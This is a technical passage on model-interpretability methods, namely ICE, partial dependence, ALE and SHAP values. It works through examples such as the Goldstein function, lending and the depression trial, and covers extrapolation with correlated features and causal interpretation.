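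Equal ICE and PD scores do not always mean that there is no interaction, although the paper treats them as a sign of this. In the lending example, a large debt raises the prediction by 5 points for high earners and 25 for low earners. Both curves rise, so nothing cancels and the two scores for debt are the same. The variation between the curves would reveal the interaction, because one curve is five times as steep. But this variation is zero for x₂ in the Goldstein function, where the curves are equally steep and differ only in direction. An analyst therefore needs both the score comparison and the variation, and the paper recommends looking at the curves as well.

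A third score in the paper is the correlation between each ICE curve and the PD curve, which measures how closely their shapes match. It cannot be calculated reliably when the PD curve is flat, so the paper leaves it out for x₂ and x₃. It can also draw attention to trivial effects. In a model of the load on a wind turbine tower, the correlations varied most for wave period and platform direction, two features that hardly affected the load.

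The ICE score is higher for x₂ than for x₃ because the paper averages standard deviations, so this difference also needs careful interpretation. Averaging the variances instead would give both features 25/3. The total Sobol index, a standard measure of the share of the output's variance that involves a feature, is therefore almost the same for both, at 0.997 and 0.998.

The paper also compares these scores with average SHAP values, but its figures of 0.552, 1.750 and 0.750 are inconsistent with the function. The derivation above gives average absolute values of 0.1 for x₁ and 1.25 for both x₂ and x₃. The values for x₂ and x₃ must be equal because the two features share one interaction. The paper's separate SHAP score for that interaction, 1.246, is consistent with the function.

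### Grouping similar curves

Scores help to find interactions but don't show what they look like. ICE plots do, but with many cases they suffer from what *Beyond Additive Decompositions* describes as the "spaghetti plot" problem. A compromise is to divide the cases into a few groups and draw an average curve for each. Britton (2019), in *VINE*, calls these regional explanations and finds the groups in three steps:

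1. Cluster the ICE curves that have similar slopes.
2. For each cluster, find the single rule, such as "x₃ is below 0", that best separates its members from the other cases.
3. Merge clusters whose rules use the same feature and a similar threshold.

Britton evaluated the resulting plots by trying to reproduce the model's predictions using only the information the plots display. On several data sets, these plots did better than PD plots. This test measures how much information a plot contains, not how much a reader would take from it.

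Clustering the curves before looking for a rule can produce groups that no simple rule describes. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio showed this with a random forest fitted to 500 simulated cases. The true slope of x₂ was 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on x₁ and x₃. VINE separated the curves sensibly by x₃ when it used two clusters, but when it used five and merged them into three, two of the groups still mixed curves with clearly different shapes.

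#### Splitting the data to make the curves agree

Their own method, REPID, looks for the rule and the groups at the same time. It first centres each ICE curve by subtracting the curve's own average. It then tries every possible split of the data on another feature and calculates, for each of the two resulting regions,

R = Σ over grid values v, Σ over cases i in the region, [ICEᵢ(v) − PD(v)]²

where ICEᵢ is the centred curve of case i and PD is the average of the centred curves in that region. The method keeps the split with the smallest total R and repeats the process inside each region. Main effects cancel in the subtraction, so R measures only interactions. If R is zero, every curve in the region has the same shape as the regional PD curve.

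The four-person example shows how this works. The ICE curves for x₁ had slopes of −1 for A, 0 for B, 2 for C and 3 for D, and the PD curve had a slope of 1. Over the grid −1, 0 and 1, R is 20 for the whole group. The splits on x₂ give the following totals:

| Split | Slopes of the two regional PD curves | Total R |
|---|---|---|
| A / B, C, D | −1 and 1.67 | 9.3 |
| A, B / C, D | −0.5 and 2.5 | 2 |
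| A, B, C / D | 0.33 and 3 | 9.3 |

REPID would separate A and B from C and D, removing 90% of the disagreement between the curves. The two regional curves describe these people much better than a single curve with a slope of 1, although neither exactly matches any one person's curve.

In the simulation with four slopes, REPID split first on x₃, which removed 83.5% of the disagreement. It then split both regions on x₁, which brought the total to 97.5%. These are the two features that interact with x₂ in the simulated data, and x₃ has the stronger interaction.

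Real data are less tidy than simulated data. For a random forest that predicted survival on the Titanic, REPID removed 64% of the variation between the ICE curves for age, mostly by splitting on sex, class and fare. The overall PD curve falls until about age 20 and then levels off. In the regional curves, the predicted chance of survival drops sharply between infancy and the twenties for men in the middle and lower classes, but is high at every age for women who travelled in the upper or middle class or paid a high fare.

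#### Several features and other plots

REPID produces a different set of regions for each feature, which makes the plots hard to compare. GADGET, a method by Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, adds up R for several features and chooses splits that suit all of them. It also works with SHAP dependence plots and with accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, which add up small changes in prediction measured near the observed data. In their variant of the Goldstein function, GADGET needed a single split, at x₃ = −0.003, which removed 98.6% of the disagreement between the ICE curves for the feature whose slope changes sign.

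Another simulation, repeated 30 times, included interactions among three or four features. The slope of x₁ depended on the other four features in a hierarchy that defined five regions. With a boosted tree model, every version of GADGET found the correct first split. The version based on ICE curves continued to a second level of splits in 90% of the runs, but the version based on SHAP values did so in only 10%. SHAP gives each feature only a third of a three-way interaction, so the variation left after the first split was apparently too small to trigger another. Recalculating the SHAP values inside each region raised the figure to 87%. The first split had turned three-way interactions into two-way ones, which count for more in SHAP values.

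Splits can also reflect noise, so Herbinger, Wright and colleagues shuffle the outcomes, refit the model and measure how much the curves differ when no real effects remain. They repeat this many times and keep only the features whose curves differ more in the original model than in 95% of the refitted ones. In a simulation with one true interaction, GADGET based on ICE curves split only on the two features involved when it used this filter. Without the filter, it also split on a feature that was merely correlated with one of them.

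#### Recent successors

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) brings these methods into one framework by treating them all as ways to reduce disagreement between explanations. PD curves, SHAP values and ICE curves computed on the same cases differ only in how much of each interaction they include, so splitting the data until the interactions disappear makes all three agree.

They tested this on hourly bicycle rental records, learning the regions from one part of the data and evaluating them on another. With a boosted tree model, 30% of the original disagreement between ICE and PD curves remained after one level of splits, 12% after two and 4% after three. The results for a neural network and a random forest were almost the same. Much of the disagreement came from the interaction between hour and working day, which Hiabu and colleagues also found in bicycle rental data.

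Regions work best when an effect changes abruptly, as it does at x₃ = 0 in the Goldstein function. If the effect changes smoothly, as in the four-person example, many regions may be needed, and a reader could end up with almost as many curves as before. GRANITE can reduce the number of regions by leaving two-way interactions in place and splitting only to remove interactions among three or more features. For the bicycle data, this produced a split between working days and other days, with a two-feature plot of hour and temperature for each.

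*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses regions to build a model rather than to explain an existing one. It chooses regions where a feature's curves agree closely, then fits a model with one curve per region for that feature. It splits where the curves disagree most because the disagreement within a region equals the smallest squared error that any single curve could have there.

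Restricting the comparison group to a region can also bring a SHAP value closer to a what-if answer. Suppose we compare the person with x₂ = 0.8 and x₃ = 0.5 only with cases where x₃ is at least 0. The function in that region is 0.2·x₁ + 5·x₂, which has no interactions. The SHAP value of x₂ becomes 4, which is how much the prediction would fall if x₂ were set to 0. But the SHAP value of x₃ becomes 0, even though moving x₃ below zero would lower the prediction by 8. x₃ now affects the explanation only through the choice of region, so a reader who sees only the SHAP values would miss its influence.

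## Simulations with correlated features

The three features in the Goldstein function are independent, so the simulated data cover every combination of their values. When features are correlated, some combinations are missing from the data, but PD and ICE plots still require predictions for them. Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, gives the example of a 6-year-old child who is 193 cm tall. Few readers would trust a curve that depends on a prediction for such a child, but Grömping is more concerned about possible combinations that are missing from the training data, because a flexible model can be badly wrong about those too.

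### An empty quadrant

Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases with two features between −1 and 1 that were never both positive. The other three quadrants were equally common. The outcome was

Y = 10·x₁² + (1 if x₂ ≥ 0, otherwise 0) + noise

Each ICE curve for x₁ from the fitted random forest has a dot at the case's real value. The curves for cases with positive x₂ have no dots to the right of zero, because none of these cases has a positive x₁. The curves still rise there, roughly in proportion to x₁², because the forest has extended a pattern from the quadrants where it had data.

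This extrapolation agrees with the formula, but nobody could have known that from the data. A formula with different outcomes in the empty quadrant would have produced the same 1,000 cases and therefore the same forest. Goldstein and colleagues add that other algorithms will probably extrapolate differently, and that whether an extrapolation is acceptable depends on the application.

A PD plot hides the problem because it shows only the average prediction. A third of the cases have a positive x₂, so at every positive value of x₁, a third of the predictions in that average come from the empty quadrant.

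The dots also help with real data. In a neural network that predicts wine ratings, the ICE curves of many low-alcohol wines fall and then rise as pH increases, but the rising part has no dots. Goldstein and colleagues conclude that the rise is an extrapolation, probably driven by the upward trend for higher-alcohol wines.

### Points along a line

When two features are strongly correlated, most combinations of their values can have no data. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, simulated 200 cases scattered closely around the line x₂ = x₁, with a correlation of about 0.97. The outcome was x₁ + x₂², without noise. Apley fitted a single decision tree with 100 leaves, which was about the best size in tests on held-out data.

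The true function is additive, so the PD plot should show a straight line for x₁ and part of a parabola for x₂. But the PD value at x₁ = 0.2 includes predictions for points such as (0.2, 0.9), far from any data. The true value there is 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01. If the tree reaches that point through splits on x₂ alone, it returns the value for real cases near (0.9, 0.9), which is about 1.7. Apley's tree made such errors, and its PD curve for x₁ was much too high at small values of x₁. Where x₁ is large and x₂ is small, the tree's predictions were too low, so the PD curve for x₂ was too low at small values of x₂.

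Averaging over the conditional distribution avoids both corners, but each curve then combines the effects of both features. Since x₂ is nearly equal to x₁, the average prediction is about v + v² for cases with x₁ = v and about the same for cases with x₂ = v. In Apley's plots, the two conditional curves were close to each other. Friedman designed PD plots to avoid this mixing of effects.

### How an ALE plot works

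Apley's solution, which he published with Jingyu Zhu in 2020, is to average changes in prediction instead of the predictions themselves. The definition for a smooth model is

ALE(v) = ∫ E[∂f(u, Z)/∂u | feature = u] du − c

where u runs from the lowest observed value of the feature up to v. The expression in the brackets is the slope of the prediction at u, and the average covers only cases whose real value is u. The integral adds up these average slopes, and the constant c shifts the curve so that its average over the data is zero.

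In practice, the calculation replaces slopes with small differences, so it also works for trees:

1. Divide the feature's observed range into intervals that contain about the same number of cases.
2. For each case, set the feature to the upper edge of its own interval and record the prediction. Do the same for the lower edge, and subtract.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.
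5. Subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero.

Each case moves only within its own interval, so the calculation stays close to the data. Subtracting also removes the contribution of the other feature. For the function x₁ + x₂², the difference for one case is (upper edge + x₂²) − (lower edge + x₂²), and x₂² cancels.

For the 100-leaf tree, the ALE curves were close to the true line and the true parabola. Apley then repeated the experiment with neural networks, adding noise to the outcome and fitting a network to each of 50 new data sets. The ALE curves were close to the truth every time, but many of the PD curves were so inaccurate that Apley considered them of little use.

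These networks explained between 96.5% and 97.5% of the variation in held-out data, close to the limit of about 97.2% set by the noise. But the held-out cases lie along the same line as the training cases, so a good score on them is no evidence that predictions away from that line are reliable.

#### Speed, and a case where the plots agree

Apley also compared PD and ALE plots on 1994 census records of 30,162 people, using a boosted tree model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The plots were nearly identical. Both showed the predicted chance of earning that much rising with education, with age until about 50, and with weekly work hours up to about 50.

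The difference was in computing time, with an ALE curve taking about 9 seconds and a PD curve about 9 minutes. For the interaction between age and hours, the ALE plot took 15 seconds and the PD plot 35 minutes, even though the PD plot used a coarser grid. ALE needs two predictions per case for one feature and four for a pair, regardless of the number of intervals, whereas a PD plot needs more predictions as its grid grows. Fast exact methods such as Woodelf++ have since removed much of this advantage for tree models.

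An ALE interaction plot is easy to misread because it leaves out the main effects. For 75-year-olds, the plotted interaction fell by 0.5 on the log-odds scale as hours rose from 35 to 80 a week. When Apley added the main effect of hours, the prediction for these people rose by about 0.6.

### When correlated features also interact

PD and ALE curves have the same shape for additive models. They can differ when correlated features interact, and the ALE curve is then hard to interpret.

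In the four-person example, the model was x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂, and the predictions for A, B, C and D changed by −1, 0, 2 and 3 per unit of x₁. Suppose that A and B, whose x₂ is negative, have observed values of x₁ between −1 and 0, while C and D have values between 0 and 1. With these two intervals, the ALE curve falls by 0.5 from −1 to 0, the average change for A and B, then rises by 2.5 from 0 to 1, the average change for C and D. Yet all four ICE curves are straight lines, so nobody's prediction falls and then rises. The ALE curve bends because it averages different people on each side of zero.

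The same happens with the function f = x₁·x₂ when both features are standardised and normally distributed with correlation ρ. The slope in x₁ is x₂, which averages ρu among cases with x₁ = u. Adding up these slopes gives

ALE(x₁) = ½·ρ·(x₁² − 1)

while the PD function is zero everywhere. (Apley's 2016 draft gives ρ(x₁² − 1), without the ½ that the definition requires.) The model contains no squared term, so the parabola comes entirely from the correlation.

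Apley argues that the parabola may still be the more revealing answer. If ρ is large and positive, most cases with a positive x₁ also have a positive x₂, so raising x₁ raises their predictions. For most cases with a negative x₁, raising x₁ lowers the predictions, which matches the shape of a parabola. But Apley also calls the debate largely academic, because nobody should interpret main effects on their own when interactions are strong.

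#### Grömping's defence of PD plots

Grömping rejects this argument, because it would equally excuse the conditional average, which everyone agrees is unsuitable. Her test case is the model

f = 200 + x₁ − 0.5·x₂ + 0.1·x₁·x₂

where x₁ averages 10 and x₂ averages 50. The PD curve for x₂ has a slope of 0.5 whatever the correlation. The slope of the ALE curve depends on it:

| Correlation | ALE slope at x₂ = 40 | ALE slope at x₂ = 60 | PD slope |
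|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.5 |

The model is identical in all three rows, but an analyst who saw only the ALE curves would think that the effect of x₂ levels off in one population and accelerates in another. Grömping concludes that PD plots are the only conceptually convincing choice of the three.

That conclusion applies to models that extrapolate well, as a correctly specified linear model does. Grömping also fitted two random forests to 2,000 simulated cases with a correlation of −0.9. Both explained 95.3% of the variation in the training data, but across the whole range of feature combinations their mean squared errors were 336 and 133, compared with 0.04 for the correct linear model.

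For the worse forest, the PD curve was almost flat. The ICE plot showed that the real cases sat on short rising stretches of their curves, and that the curves fell nearly everywhere else. At any value of x₂, the falling stretches outnumbered the rising ones and cancelled them in the average. The ALE curve used only the stretches near real cases, and in the middle of the range it rose at about the right rate. Grömping acknowledges this but is not confident that ALE curves always estimate something reasonable.

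The dispute therefore depends on how far the analyst can trust the model away from the data. Drawing both curves is a useful check. The two curves agree if a feature enters the model only through its own additive term, so a clear difference indicates an interaction, which may be real or may exist only in the model's extrapolations.

#### One person's curve

ALE cannot explain a single prediction. Each case contributes one small difference in one interval, so ALE has no individual curves like those in an ICE plot. The average effect can also be far from an individual's. In the model x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂, the person at (1, −0.7) has a slope of −0.4 in x₁, while the PD slope is 1 and the ALE slope is 1.6. The ALE slope differs from this person's because people with x₁ = 1 have an average x₂ of 0.3, and this person's is −0.7.

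Grömping proposes a compromise called a stratified PD plot. The analyst divides the cases into groups by a correlated feature, averages the ICE curves within each group, and draws each average only over the values that occur in that group. For the worse forest, the curves rose in the three groups with the highest x₁ and fell slightly in the group with the lowest. The true slope is positive whenever x₁ is above 5, as it is for almost all cases, so the plot recovered most of the pattern.

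In data on 392 car models, engine displacement and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90. In Grömping's stratified plot, predicted fuel economy fell steeply as displacement increased among the least powerful cars, but hardly at all among the most powerful. It also makes sense to restrict a single ICE curve to the range where similar cases exist, since the curve is most trustworthy there.

### SHAP values use the same predictions

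Interventional SHAP values are averages of differences between PD functions, so they also depend on extrapolation. A variant of the lending example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the lender has equal numbers of high earners with small debts, high earners with large debts, and low earners with small debts, but has never had a low earner with a large debt. Two models both predict 5%, 10% and 15% for the three existing groups. For the missing group, one model extrapolates to 40% and the other to 20%.

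| Percentage points | Model that extrapolates to 40% | Model that extrapolates to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the PD curve from a small to a large debt | 11.7 | 5 |
| SHAP value of a high earner's large debt | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Rise in the high earner's ICE curve | 5 | 5 |

The two models make the same prediction for every applicant the lender has seen, but the SHAP value is twice as large under one as under the other. The high earner's ICE curve is unaffected, because high earners with both sizes of debt exist. A low earner's ICE curve would include predictions for the missing group, but she could see exactly where from the dots on the plot. A SHAP value is a single number with no equivalent of those dots.

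#### Conditional SHAP values

Conditional SHAP values, also called observational, avoid the missing group. They replace the PD function with the average prediction among cases that share the known values:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, Z) | the features in S equal x_S]

In the lending variant, the average prediction is 10%. Everyone with a large debt is a high earner, so knowing about the debt leaves the average at 10%. The average for high earners is 7.5%, and learning about the large debt then raises it to 10%. Debt adds 0 percentage points if it is known first and 2.5 if it is known second, so its conditional SHAP value is the average of the two, 1.25, under both models.

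The person at (1, −0.7) shows what changes when the features merely lean towards each other. The correlation is 0.3, and if the features follow a bivariate normal distribution, a person with x₁ = v has an expected x₂ of 0.3·v. The expected prediction for such people is

v + 0.3·v + 2·v·(0.3·v) = 1.3·v + 0.6·v²

The model treats the two features alike, so the same formula holds for people with x₂ = v.

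| What is known | Interventional average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| x₂ = −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.616 |
| Both | −1.1 | −1.1 |

The conditional SHAP value of x₁ is therefore

½ × [(1.9 − 0.6) + (−1.1 + 0.616)] = ½ × (1.3 − 0.484) ≈ 0.41

compared with an interventional value of 0. The value of x₂ moves from −1.7 to −2.11, so the total is still −1.7. The first feature now gets credit because x₁ = 1 usually goes with an above-average x₂, which would raise the prediction. This person's x₂ is below average, but that becomes known only in the second step. Neither value reveals that raising x₁ would lower this person's prediction.

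As the correlation ρ increases, the interventional value, 0.3 − ρ, falls and the conditional value, 0.3 + 0.36·ρ, rises. The two are equal only if the features are uncorrelated.

#### The argument over which average to use

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional version is correct. They rely on computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observing that a variable has a value and setting it to that value. When an analyst sets a model's debt input to a large value, the other inputs stay the same, however strongly debt and income are correlated among real applicants. Leaving a feature out should therefore mean averaging over its marginal distribution.

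The original theory behind SHAP used conditional averages, which the software approximated with interventional ones. Janzing and colleagues think interventional averages are the correct choice, and they consider later efforts to improve SHAP by making it properly conditional to be flawed.

If the model is f = x₁ and x₂ is only correlated with x₁, the conditional SHAP value of x₂ is ½·ρ·x₂. At a correlation of 0.9, a person with x₂ = 2 gets a SHAP value of 0.9 for a feature the model doesn't use. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, show that as the correlation approaches 1, the unused feature's average squared SHAP value approaches that of the feature the model uses, which they call a severe drawback.

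*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reports the opposing argument that interventional values may give incorrect explanations when features are highly correlated. Janzing and colleagues' reasoning establishes which average describes the model's use of its inputs, but that average can still include predictions that nobody has reason to trust. Explanations that rely on extrapolated predictions can also be made misleading on purpose.

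*Causal Shapley Values* proposes a third kind of value, which measures a feature's total effect on the prediction and separates it into direct and indirect parts. If a higher income leads people to borrow more, for instance, the value for income also includes its effect through debt. The analyst has to supply the causal relationships among the features.

Liu and colleagues side with Janzing and colleagues but distinguish between understanding the model and learning about the process that produced the data. An analyst studying the model may be interested in how it behaves outside the data, and the model's PD function is well defined. The true PD function of the process, however, generally cannot be determined when features are dependent, because the data contain no information about the missing combinations of feature values. The analyst then needs a further assumption, such as a known formula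 for the relationship.

### Two versions of TreeSHAP

An analyst who chooses interventional values may not get them from the software. The fast, path-dependent version of TreeSHAP in popular libraries uses Friedman's shortcut, which weights branches using only the cases that reached each split, so its values are neither interventional nor fully conditional.

Liu and colleagues prove that this version is inconsistent, meaning that its error can remain even with unlimited data. It uses the wrong share of the cases for each branch, and more records only make the estimate of that share more precise.

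They confirmed this in 100 simulations with boosted tree models and two features whose correlation was only 0.3. As the background sample grew, the error of path-dependent TreeSHAP did not shrink, while the error of their own algorithm, FastPD, fell substantially. FastPD was more accurate even when the features were uncorrelated, because path-dependent TreeSHAP uses only part of the background data at each split.

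The other version, interventional TreeSHAP, is consistent but slow. With 8,000 records, seven features and a model of 20 trees, it took 295 seconds. Calculating every PD function directly took 13,722 seconds, while FastPD took 1.26. Path-dependent TreeSHAP was faster still, at 0.09 seconds, so the correct answer takes slightly longer to compute.

The errors also appear outside simulations. Liu and colleagues compared importance scores for the leading main effects and interactions on 96 benchmark data sets. The path-dependent shortcut was off by more than 30% for at least one of these effects in 33 data sets. FastPD, using only 100 background records, was off by that much in 9.

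The two methods also supported different conclusions on a census income data set. In FastPD's estimates, the interaction between age and family role slightly raised the predicted income of husbands of prime working age and had little or a slightly negative effect for wives. The shortcut showed no effect for either group.

FastPD corrects an error in the calculation but doesn't improve the model's extrapolations. It returns the exact average of the model's predictions, including those for feature combinations that don't occur.

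### An importance score based on ALE

Zhu and Apley try to remove extrapolation from importance scores, which rank features for a whole model. Their score for a feature's main effect is the variance of its ALE curve. To include interactions, they keep the small differences from each interval separate. They then build paths by joining one difference from every interval, linking cases whose other features are similar. The total score is the variance across all the paths. Each path combines differences from many cases, so it is not an individual's curve either.

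They tested the score on Apley's earlier design, with 200 noisy cases along a line and a neural network refitted to each of 100 new data sets. Both features should be about equally important, each scoring roughly 0.3 in the units of the prediction. They computed SHAP scores as the root of the average squared SHAP value. These scores were correct on average but varied widely between data sets. In the worst data set, they were 0.689 for x₁ and 0.005 for x₂, which made x₂ appear irrelevant. The worst pair of ALE scores was 0.202 and 0.379.

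More data reduced this instability but didn't solve the problem. Zhu and Apley simulated 10,000 cases in which x₁ and x₂ interact, x₃ has only a main effect, and the correlation between x₂ and x₃ is 0.9. Three kinds of model each explained about 97% of the variation in held-out data. The first row below gives the scores that follow from the true formula.

| Model | SHAP: x₁ | SHAP: x₂ | SHAP: x₃ | ALE: x₁ | ALE: x₂ | ALE: x₃ |
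|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.15 |
| Neural network | 1.31 | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.14 |
| Boosted trees | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.17 |
| Random forest | 1.28 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.24 |

The SHAP scores were right for the neural network, but for the random forest they ranked the least important of the three features first. Zhu and Apley attribute this to extrapolation. When they tested the models on cases with independent features, the tree models, especially the forest, were much less accurate than the neural network. The ALE scores put the features in the right order for all three models.

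In bicycle rental data, the ALE score ranked the working-day variable second of ten features, while the SHAP score ranked it fourth. Most of the variable's influence comes from its interaction with the hour, and SHAP assigns each feature only half of a two-way interaction. The rankings would still differ even if the model extrapolated perfectly.

Computing the ALE scores took at most about 3 seconds per feature in the larger examples, while computing SHAP scores with a general-purpose sampling method took 12 to 40 minutes. ALE scores cannot replace SHAP values for explaining one person's prediction, because a variance across paths cannot be divided into shares of that prediction.

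## Real data and claims about cause

Goldstein and colleagues fitted a random forest to the records of 332 Pima Indians. The model's average predicted risk of diabetes rises with the thickness of the skin fold over the triceps. They expected this, because a thick skin fold is a sign of obesity, a major risk factor. The curve of these averages describes the model accurately, but it doesn't show that thinning the skin fold alone would prevent diabetes.

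An analyst may draw a PD plot to describe a fitted model or to learn about the world through that model. For the first aim, Liu and colleagues use the PD function of the fitted model f. For the second, the target is the ground-truth PD function, which replaces f with the true relationship f*, such as the actual rate of diabetes among people with given features. A curve meant to describe the model can be wrong only through errors in calculation, but one meant to describe the world can also be wrong wherever f differs from f*. Liu and colleagues point out that the same difficulty arises when an analyst trains a tree model to imitate a neural network and then explains the tree model, because the imitation may be inaccurate.

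Even a perfect estimate of f* only describes how outcomes differ between people with different features. Predicting what would happen if somebody changed a feature requires an experiment or assumptions about causes.

### A depression trial

Goldstein and colleagues also analysed a clinical trial that compared cognitive therapy, the antidepressant paroxetine and a placebo. They excluded the placebo group, leaving 156 patients with 37 recorded characteristics each, such as age, income and earlier medication. The outcome was the patient's score on the Hamilton depression scale after 15 weeks, where a lower score means less depression. A linear, additive analysis had shown no statistically significant difference between the two active treatments.

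Goldstein and colleagues fitted BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), a sum of many small trees that can contain interactions. They then switched every patient in the model from cognitive therapy to paroxetine. The PD curve was flat, but the individual curves crossed. The switch changed the predicted score by −3 to +3 points depending on the patient, a range they consider highly significant for patients. The model generally predicted better results from cognitive therapy for married patients and from paroxetine for unmarried patients.

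The conclusions a doctor can draw from this depend on how patients were assigned to treatments, which Goldstein and colleagues do not state. If the assignment was random, the two groups differ only by chance apart from treatment. Comparing their average outcomes then estimates the effect of treatment, and comparing only the married patients estimates the effect for them. Switching the treatment in the model also involves little extrapolation, because every kind of patient could have received either treatment. If doctors or patients chose the treatment, patients with more severe illness might have received paroxetine more often. The model could correct for this only to the extent that the 37 characteristics reflect severity.

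Random assignment would not justify a causal claim about marriage itself, because nobody assigned patients to be married. Marital status could be a proxy for something else, such as support at home, so the plot gives no reason to think that getting married would make a patient respond better to therapy.

#### Why an ICE curve is not a patient's own effect

Goldstein and colleagues write that switching the treatment in the model shows how the same patient might have responded to the other one. But each patient received only one treatment, so the model has to predict the other outcome from patients with similar records. Even with random assignment and a perfect model, the change along patient i's curve would be an average over all patients with the same recorded characteristics zᵢ:

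ICEᵢ(paroxetine) − ICEᵢ(therapy) = E[Y(paroxetine) − Y(therapy) | Z = zᵢ]

Y(paroxetine) is the score a patient would have after taking paroxetine, and Y(therapy) is the score the same patient would have after therapy.

Suppose patients with the same record come in two equally common types. Compared with therapy, paroxetine would raise the score by 6 points for one type and lower it by 2 for the other. All these patients have the same ICE curve, which rises by 2 points and so matches the effect for neither type. More patients would not solve this, because the trial never records both outcomes for the same person.

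The actual model explained only about 40% of the variation in scores (R² ≈ 0.40). Goldstein and colleagues calculated R² on the same patients they had used to fit the model, so its accuracy for new patients is probably lower.

### Testing whether an interaction is real

A flexible model fitted to 156 patients can produce crossing curves by chance. Goldstein and colleagues checked for this with their line-up test, in which the analyst tries to pick out the real ICE plot when it is mixed with 19 plots from artificial data without the suspected interaction. For the depression trial, they created these data from a model of the form g(treatment) + h(other features), which can include interactions among the other features but none with treatment. They randomly flipped the signs of this model's errors and added them back to its predictions, so each patient's error kept its size. Picking out the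 real plot is significant at the 5% level, and the analyst doesn't have to specify the interaction's form in advance.

Goldstein and colleagues thought the real plot for the depression trial was distinctive enough to stand out among more than 20 plots, but the real plot for pH in the wine data was easy to confuse with a fake. The pH plot came from a small neural network they had fitted to data on 5,000 Portuguese white wines. The network used 11 chemical measurements of each wine to predict the median rating from three blind tasters.

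In the wine data, moving from the lowest to the highest pH changed predictions by roughly 40% of the range of ratings, compared with almost 20% of the range of scores in the depression trial. The wine data set was also about 30 times as large as the trial's. The line-up was still unconvincing, because similar networks produced curves with effects this large even when pH had no interactions. Widely spread ICE curves are therefore weak evidence of a real interaction until the analyst knows how much spread the model produces without one.

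The clear result for depression has limits too. Goldstein and colleagues do not report using independent viewers, and anyone who has already seen the real plot will pick it out more easily. The test also shows only that treatment interacts with some other variable, not necessarily marital status. Before choosing treatments by marital status, a clinic would need to test that rule on new patients.

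### When a PD curve estimates a causal effect

Most data don't come from trials. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that the PD formula is identical to the back-door adjustment, which Judea Pearl published in 1993 as a way to estimate causal effects without an experiment:

E[Y | do(v)] = ∫ E[Y | v, z] dP(z)

The left-hand side is the average outcome if somebody set the feature to v for everyone. The term E[Y | v, z] on the right-hand side is the average outcome among people with values v and z, and the integral averages it over everyone's z. If the model predicts E[Y | v, z] correctly, the right-hand side is the PD function.

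The formula gives the causal effect under two conditions. First, the feature of interest must not affect any of the other features. Second, the other features must block every back-door path, which is a chain of causal links between the feature and the outcome that begins with a cause of the feature. The usual example is a path through a common cause of both.

In the lending example, the PD curve rises by 15 percentage points from a small debt to a large one, while the average predictions for people with small and large debts differ by only 3. Suppose the four predictions are the true default rates, income affects both debt and default, and nothing else affects both. Then the 15 points are the causal effect of giving everyone a large debt instead of a small one. If a gambling habit that the lender doesn't record also leads people to borrow and to default, the 15 points will probably overstate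 the effect.

Accurate predictions do not guarantee that either condition holds. Zhao and Hastie give the example of a teacher who predicts hours of study from grades. Predicted hours may rise steadily with the grade, but adding points to a student's grade will not change how long the student studied. They also describe a pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. The hospital had a policy of sending these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. Using the model to decide who needed intensive care could have deprived them of that treatment.

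#### Houses, cars and news articles

Zhao and Hastie applied PD and ICE plots to several public data sets. The plots often gave a very different impression from the raw data.

| Data | Feature | Raw association | PD or ICE plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 506 areas of Boston | Distance to employment centres | Homes further out cost more | Price falls with distance, mostly close to the city |
| 398 car models | Acceleration time | Strongly related to fuel economy | Small effect, and models disagree on its direction |
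| 39,797 news articles | Number of keywords | Articles with more keywords get more shares | Much smaller effect, only below four keywords |
| 39,797 news articles | Emotional tone of the title | Shares differ by up to 30% | Shares differ by at most 10% |

In the first row, both trends may be correct. Areas near the centre may have more crime, which lowers house prices. The raw association includes this indirect effect, while the ICE curves hold crime and everything else fixed, so they show what buyers would pay to live closer to the centre.

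Zhao and Hastie also looked at air pollution in the Boston data, using three kinds of tree model. In all three, the predicted house price barely changed with the concentration of nitrogen oxides until about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where the price dropped. The random forest's ICE curves all fell sharply at about the same point. The drop can be read as causal only if pollution affects no other feature in the data, which Zhao and Hastie consider reasonable, and the data include every common cause of pollution and price. They leave open whether the drop is causal. Agreement among the models can't settle this, because all three were trained on the same data, so any common cause missing from the data is missing from all of them.

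Zhao and Hastie call the name "individual conditional expectation" potentially misleading. An ICE curve shows the expected outcome after a change only if the features it holds fixed would really stay the same.

### Effects that pass through other features

Features often respond to one another. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, use an invented example in which parents' income P affects school funding F, and both affect a graduate's starting salary S. Without the random variation, the formulas are

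F = 2P³

S = F − P²

All three are on arbitrary scales. The table shows what happens if P rises from 0.5 to 1.

| | P = 0.5 | P = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | 0.25 | 2 | +1.75 |
| Salary if funding responds | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Salary if funding stays at 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

The total effect of higher parental income is positive, but its direct effect is negative. A PD plot of the salary formula would show only the direct effect, a fall of 0.75.

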